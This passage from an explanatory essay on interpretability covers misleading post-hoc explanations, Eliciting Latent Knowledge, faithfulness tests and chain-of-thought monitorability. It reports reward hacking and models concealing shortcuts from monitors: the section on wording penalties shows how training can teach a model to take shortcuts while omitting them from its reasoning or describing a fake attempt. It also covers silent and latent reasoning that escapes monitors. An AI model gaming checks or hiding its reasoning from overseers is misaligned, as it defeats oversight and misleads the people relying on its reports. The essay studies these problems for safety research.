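Rudin also points out that an explanation can predict a model's answers almost perfectly while relying on completely different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of the same. But Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS uses race only indirectly, through its correlation with age and criminal history in the data. Rudin prefers to call such simple models "summaries of predictions", because they show trends in a system's answers and not how it computes them.

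The same kind of correlation can hide a feature that a model does use. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether hiding features this way could make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They used records of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail, with 37 features each. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

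Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted. It was right 83.3% of the time. The researchers also produced three sets of readable rules that imitated its predictions. They measured each explanation's *fidelity*, which is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the model:

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[E(x) \ne B(x)]\big]$$

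Here $B$ is the model and $E$ is the explanation. Each of 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and court record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
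| Explanation with jail and court record only, out of the four | 98.2% | 88% |

Almost nobody trusted the model when its explanation included race and gender, but most students would deploy it when the explanation left them out, even though the researchers had warned that the explanations showed only correlations. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

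The groups were very small. The first three percentages imply groups of 11, 10 and 10, which leaves 10 people for the last group, but 88% of 10 is not a whole number. If 8 of those 10 trusted the model, compared with 1 of the 11 who saw its real rules, a difference this large would still arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

Higher fidelity would not have solved the problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an example in which a permitted feature $x_1$ and a prohibited feature $x_2$ always have the same value. If the model answers "yes" when $x_2 \ge 0$, an explanation that predicts "yes" when $x_1 \ge 0$ has perfect fidelity but names the wrong feature. In real data, the correlation is weaker, but several permitted features together can often predict a prohibited one.

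Lakkaraju and Bastani left out race on purpose, but an incomplete vocabulary can have the same effect by accident. For example, the precondition search identifies an unlit lamp as the cause because "switch on" is missing from the list. People who believe that no bail model should use race may not think to include it in their vocabulary. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations can easily be generated to confirm what users already believe, because users supply the concepts.

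Asking further questions can help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining students explore the model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. This works only if users think of the right question and the system's answers are truthful. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that such explanations are of very limited use when providers and recipients have opposing interests. Even for standard models on simple data, several explanations may fit, and there can be no way in principle to settle which is right. The paper suggests that outside experts examine the system itself instead.

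### A reporter that learns what people would say

The worst problem discussed so far is that the detectors for the user's concepts may be inaccurate. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a deeper one. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. To predict well, the system may need internal information about where the diamond really is. People therefore train a *reporter*, a second model that reads the system's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

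People supply the correct answers in situations they understand, and training rewards the reporter for matching those answers. But two different reporters would do equally well. One translates the information in the system's activations, while the other works out what a person watching the camera would believe. They give different answers only when people are wrong, which is when people most need the translation. For example, a thief might have put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

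A concept classifier that reads activations has the same problem. Suppose the system's model of the switch game tracks whether the switch is really on, and someone paints the switch cell pink while the switch is off. A classifier for "switch on" could use either the true state or the colour that people see. Both versions would match every label on ordinary boards, so adding more of those boards would not separate them. Adding painted boards could make matters worse, because people who didn't know about the paint would label them "on", and training would then favour the classifier that reports what people believe.

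Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered various remedies, such as training that favours simpler or faster reporters, and for each described a situation where it could fail. Their argument concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often real reporters would learn to imitate people.

Jacovi and Goldberg similarly point out that training a program on explanations people wrote makes its output plausible but doesn't guarantee that the output is faithful. The system that Das and colleagues built for Connect 4 has this weakness, since it retrieves reasons that people gave for similar moves, whether or not the agent's choice depended on them.

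The foil method offers some protection because it checks concepts against their consequences. On the painted board, the mistaken classifier reports that the switch is on, but in the system's own model each push costs 10. On ordinary boards with the switch on, a push costs 1, so the search can't use "switch on" to explain the high cost. With enough samples, and if no other concept on the list happens to fit, it will report that its vocabulary is insufficient. The method can catch this error because the switch affects a cost that the system can calculate. A false report about the diamond might not affect anything that people thought to check.

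### Changing a concept and watching the decision

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the more harm a wrong explanation would do, the more confident the system should be before giving one. For instance, if a wrong explanation does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should explain itself only when its confidence exceeds 0.9. This protects users from false claims about the game. But the confidence formula measures only how likely a precondition or cost is to be correct, so it would give the same result for the planner and the habitual agent.

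Sreedharan and Kambhampati propose testing the decision itself by changing a concept that the explanation mentions and checking whether the system chooses a different action. In the switch game, this means turning the switch on at the start. The planner then stops taking the detour, but the habitual agent still takes it, which shows that the habitual agent's decision didn't depend on whether the switch was on.

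An agent that passes this test may still not reason as the explanation suggests. After training on both kinds of board, an agent could learn to cross the cell when it is green and push when the cell is pink, without calculating any costs. Researchers could test for this by making every push cost 1. A planner given the new costs would push at once, but the trained agent would keep taking the detour until someone retrained it. The old costs would still explain why training had produced this behaviour, but not what the agent computes when it acts.

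An agent can also fail the test even though it uses the concept. Suppose an agent pushes whenever the cell is pink or the lamp is lit. If researchers change only the colour, the agent still pushes because the lamp is still lit, so they would have to change both to see an effect. Changing just one also creates a board that never occurs in the game, where a network may behave unusually.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures that give degrees instead of a pass or fail. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the output changes when researchers remove the features identified as important in the explanation, and *sufficiency* is how little it changes when they keep only those features. Suppose an agent heads for the switch with a probability of 0.9. If hiding the switch's colour lowers this to 0.2, the colour matters a lot. If the probability stays at 0.85 when the agent can see only the colour,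 the colour is nearly sufficient.

Constrained systems need such tests too. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it. Researchers once regarded attention mechanisms, which give weights to the words in a text, as inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights faithfully reflected the model's reasoning. Leakage creates the same doubt about concept bottleneck models.

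Recent tests of concept-based explanations have had mixed results. Overriding the concepts in the Go program Prism usually changed the move, and the edit that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made to a description of Claude's activations worked about half the time. The concepts influenced many of these decisions, but the tests don't show that they were the whole reason.

Plausible explanations may still be more faithful on average. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used *activation patching* to measure how faithful language models' written explanations were. This technique replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run to see the effect. Explanations that GPT-4o rated as more plausible tended to be more faithful by this measure. But the sample was small, and a user can't tell from a correlation across models whether to believe a particular explanation.

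Researchers don't agree on how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem. Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that anyone explaining a decision should first specify what the explanation is meant to get right, such as which information mattered or which strategy produced the decision. Each kind of claim needs different evidence. To support a claim about strategy, researchers need cases where similar strategies lead to different behaviour. In the switch game, researchers can tell the planner from the habitual agent using one board with the switch on, which they couldn't do with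 even a thousand boards where it is off.

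## Does a language model that writes out its reasoning reason in words?

Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Given a description of a board in the switch game, such a model might write that the switch is off, that three pushes would cost 30 and that the detour costs 9, and then choose the detour. The model may be using these sentences to decide, which would be constrained reasoning in a very large vocabulary, English. Or it may make the decision in its activations and produce the sentences alongside it, in which case English is an explanation-only vocabulary.

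The difference matters for safety. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) write that AI systems that reason in human language offer a unique opportunity to monitor them for an intent to misbehave. They add that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

### Working memory or commentary

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If $x$ is the question and $t_1, \dots, t_i$ are the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token,

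$$p(t_{i+1} \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

then picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. In each round, the activations pass through a fixed number of layers, say 80. If a calculation needs more than 80 layers in succession, the model can't finish it in one round. It has to put an intermediate result into a token and read it back.

On one reading, written reasoning is *working memory* for such results. The model compares the written 9 in the switch example with 30, so if someone changed the 9 to 90, the model would push straight away. On the other reading, the text is *commentary*. The model settles on the detour within its layers and would take it whatever number the text contained. A single answer can involve both, with only some of its sentences affecting what the model does.

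Text that serves as working memory only loosely resembles the concept values in a bottleneck. A language model learns its words from texts people wrote, but nobody draws up a list of them for the task or trains the model to write "the switch is off" only when the switch is off. A model can also give an ordinary word its own meaning, as Gemma did with "lack". English also doesn't limit the model the way a short list of concepts does.

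The answer $y$ also depends on the question $x$, because a language model computes it from the question and the written reasoning $t$ together, as $p(y \mid x, t)$. The question is a side channel through which the model can reach its answer without using the reasoning, even if every written step is true.

Wording can leak information too. A model could begin with "Let me see" when the switch is on and "Let's see" when it is off, and later rounds could use the difference. A reader wouldn't notice, just as someone who reads "bone spur present" can't tell whether the score was 0.91 or 0.97.

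### Search records from the wrong maze

To test whether reasoning text has to mean what it appears to mean, researchers need text that a computer can check for correctness. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes for this. The research group includes Kambhampati, who argued for symbols as a shared language between people and machines.

They trained small language models from scratch to find a path through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Before giving a path, each model had to write a record of a search by A\*, a standard algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest

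$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to cell $n$, and $h(n)$ is the distance from there to the goal if there were no walls. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). When the algorithm adds cell (1, 4) to the list, it records "create 1 4" followed by the costs 1 and 2, because the cell is one step from the start and at least two from the goal. A checking program can replay such a record and reject it at the first impossible step, such as one into a wall.

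Some models learned from 500,000 mazes with correct records. Others learned from the same mazes and correct paths, but the researchers shuffled the records, so each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. The table shows results on new mazes of the kind used in training and on cave-like mazes generated by random digging.

| Mazes in training | Records in training | Same kind solved | Caves solved | Valid records among correct answers, same kind |
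|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Loop-free | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Loop-free | Shuffled | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Shuffled | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

The models trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid record, yet they solved more mazes in every reported comparison than the models trained on correct records. Further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the share of mazes solved by the loop-free model with shuffled records from 83.3% to 99.5%, though its records remained invalid. The matching model with correct records reached 89.6%.

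The records still helped, since a model trained without any solved only 10% of the mazes. Each extra token may give the model another set of activations in which to work on the maze, whatever the token means. The text would then be commentary on a computation done in the activations, though that computation would still need the extra tokens. Valmeekam and colleagues also mixed correct and shuffled records. Accuracy fell when a small share were shuffled and rose again when a large share were, which suggests to them that consistency matters more than correctness.

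Even models trained only on correct records sometimes reached the right answer after writing an invalid record. On mazes harder than any in training, one such model solved 16.2%, and only about half of its right answers followed a valid record. The length of a record also had little to do with how hard the maze was. *Position* (2025), a position paper from the same group, therefore urges people to stop treating such tokens as thoughts.

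### What the maze results leave open

The checking program counts a record as invalid if it contains a single mistake. The records for the hardest mazes contained 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, or about 850 operations of five tokens each. A model with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake in each operation would write a fully valid record only 43% of the time. A model could therefore have relied on a record that was 99.9% correct but counted as invalid. This objection doesn't apply to the models with shuffled records, whose text was about the wrong maze throughout.

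Those models show that text can improve answers without meaning what it appears to mean. They don't show that a model trained on relevant text ignores its meaning. In shuffled training data, the record never helps to predict the path, so a model gains nothing by relying on what it records. A model trained on correct records can gain by relying on them, but then an error in the record can spoil the answer. This might be one reason the models trained on correct records solved fewer mazes.

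Ordinary language models also start from text in which the words are usually relevant to what follows. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3 8B, a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text, and got largely consistent results. But they still trained it further on records with the reasoning shuffled between problems, which developers don't usually do.

Better evidence for the working-memory reading comes from tests that put a hint about the answer in the prompt. A simple hint might state that the answer is 7, while a harder one might give 7 only as the result of a calculation. Emmons and colleagues found that models readily follow simple hints, even wrong ones, but have to write out their reasoning when the hint requires real computation. Dhoot reports the same effect across eleven models in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*. This fits the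 argument about layers, because a model can use a simple hint in a single round without mentioning it in the text, but has to write out intermediate results to use a harder one.

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that, in practical settings, monitors that read a model's reasoning do better than monitors that see only its actions. It also found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. Both this paper and Kambhampati's group can be right, because a text can help a monitor predict misbehaviour without accurately recording every step, just as a simple rule can predict COMPAS scores without using the features COMPAS uses.

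### Hard problems without visible working

If models write out their reasoning because they need the text to work out an answer, then monitoring is most reliable on problems too hard for a model to solve without writing. As models improve, fewer problems are that hard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published its measurements of monitorability in December 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

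One of these properties is how much a model has to write. AISI gave models mathematics problems, allowed them no written working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The ratings don't measure the model's own effort, but the results show that a decision that would take a person most of an hour may now leave no trace in the text.

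OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes. It reports that models reason better without written steps when they have a lower *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text before any training on specific tasks. For a text of $N$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Big)$$

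If the model gives each actual token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if it gives each one 1/3, the perplexity is 3. Developers try to lower perplexity because better prediction makes models more capable in general, and this can lead to silent reasoning without anyone aiming for it. In the post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiles further evidence, finds the same strong correlation, and asks all leading developers to publish their figures.

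Wang and colleagues found that some changes in architecture also help. For instance, a *looped transformer* sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. An 80-layer model that makes three passes does 240 layers of computation in succession without writing anything. The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra owes part of its performance to a new technique that may have made its reasoning less transparent, and draganover describes this as a report of looping. Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputes the report. OpenAI does say that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintended.

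A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and what it writes may be accurate. OpenAI therefore calls the ability to solve problems silently an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor. But if the model doesn't need the text to solve the task, the task itself doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will appear in the text.

A model can also leave something out of its written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning when instructed to, which the researchers considered good news for monitoring. Larger models had somewhat more control, while models with more training after the initial stage or more time to reason had less. Later work by Wang and colleagues is less reassuring, since both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can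 increase this control. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting particular content on request, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had more control than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

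### A penalty on the wording

In these tests, researchers ask a model to change its text. Training can also change the text without anyone asking. Suppose a model can either try to solve a programming task properly, which earns an average of 0.5 points, or use a shortcut that passes the automatic check without solving the task, which earns 1. To discourage shortcuts, a designer subtracts 0.2 whenever the written reasoning mentions one. A shortcut that the model mentions now earns 0.8, which is still more than a proper attempt earns on average. But a shortcut it doesn't mention earns the full 1, so training favours using the shortcut and leaving it out of the text.

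In October 2026, Google described a real case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose main results Cheng quotes, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

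These percentages have different bases, but we can compare them if we assume that shortcuts increased in line with the signs of them. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would then have been 126 at the end. The number that the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop in wording therefore probably came from fewer or vaguer words about shortcuts that the model still mentioned. Someone who judged the model by its wording would have concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts.

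The episode was an accidental test of the two readings. If the model had needed those words to take shortcuts, suppressing them should have made shortcuts rarer. Shortcuts became more common, so the words largely described this behaviour rather than producing it. Deleting "switch on" from a vocabulary used only for explanation has the same result.

This was a small training run and not part of any released model. But Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. The wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

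A penalty can distort the text even if it has nothing to do with shortcuts. To keep a model's language from drifting during reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from their values before that training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with such a penalty learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. A plausible cause is that the original model would have written about solving the problem, so writing the same kind of text kept the penalty smallest.

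Training can also make written reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when its written reasoning $T$ is informative about its output $Y$, as measured by the mutual information $I(T; Y)$. This requires no labels and no monitor, so the model gains nothing by learning to deceive a particular monitor. They tested the method on three models whose reasoning other training had made harder to monitor, for example by compressing it, and all three became easier to monitor. In models without this problem, the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, and monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses.

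In principle, a private code would get this reward as easily as plain English, because mutual information doesn't depend on whether a person can read the text. The monitors' better predictions suggest that no such code developed here. The method makes the text more like working memory, but it doesn't set what any word means.

### Reasoning in activations

Some researchers would rather have models reason without words. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* that language may not always be the best medium for reasoning. Silver and Sutton later made the same argument. Hao and colleagues' system is called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary model ends each round with a row of activations $h$, uses it to pick a token, and starts the next round from that token. Coconut skips the token and uses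 $h$ itself as the next input.

Passing activations from one round to the next can carry much more information than passing a single token. A model with 131,072 possible tokens can convey at most 17 bits by picking one, because $2^{17} = 131{,}072$. A row of 4,096 activations with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, although a network can reliably use only far fewer.

This matters when a problem branches. At a fork in a maze, a model that reasons in text writes "go left" or "go right" and continues from there, or spends many tokens describing both. Hao and colleagues found that a single continuous thought can encode several possible next steps, so the model can explore them in parallel before choosing one. Their method, Coconut, outperformed written reasoning on certain search-heavy logical tasks and offered a better trade-off between accuracy and computation.

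CODI, a later system, still uses human language as a guide. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI as training a student model to reason in activations, guided by a teacher model that writes out its steps. The student must reach the right answer and match the teacher's activations at particular steps, which encourages its hidden reasoning to follow a similar order. The study compares Coconut and CODI on models of up to about four billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, so its results don't show how well reasoning in activations would work at the largest scale.

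A model of this kind produces no text between the question and the answer for a monitor to read. People would have to explain it from outside, with classifiers for their own concepts or with descriptions such as those that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate from activations. They would be using a human vocabulary only to explain the model, without making it reason in one. Reasoning without readable text does give the model an advantage on at least some tasks.

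### Language models with a concept layer

The opposite design gives a language model a layer of named units. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built such models for two purposes, one of which was to classify texts, for instance as positive or negative reviews. The classifiers work like the image models of Koh and colleagues. They were competitive with unconstrained models and sometimes outperformed them.

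The other purpose was to write text, and there a strict bottleneck fails. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, so a model that used nothing else could have at most 1,024 different sets of probabilities for the next token. It would have to continue every text in the world in one of 1,024 ways. Sun and colleagues therefore place a second set of units, without names, beside the named ones. If $c(h)$ are the concept scores and $u(h)$ the unnamed units, the model computes its scores for the next token as

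$$W_c\, c(h) + W_u\, u(h)$$

The unnamed units are a side channel, and without a constraint they would also carry the information that belongs to the named concepts. A user who increased the unit for "positive" would then have little effect on the text, because the unnamed units would still encode "negative". To prevent this, the researchers train a small classifier to predict the concepts from the unnamed units, and at the same time train those units to make the classifier fail. With this addition, adjusting a named unit changed the generated text more reliably.

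The named units therefore let people detect and adjust a few chosen properties, such as sentiment or harmfulness, while grammar, facts and the steps of an argument remain in the unnamed part. If such a model worked out that the detour in the switch game costs 9, its concept layer would show that calculation only if someone had included the cost of a detour among the concepts.
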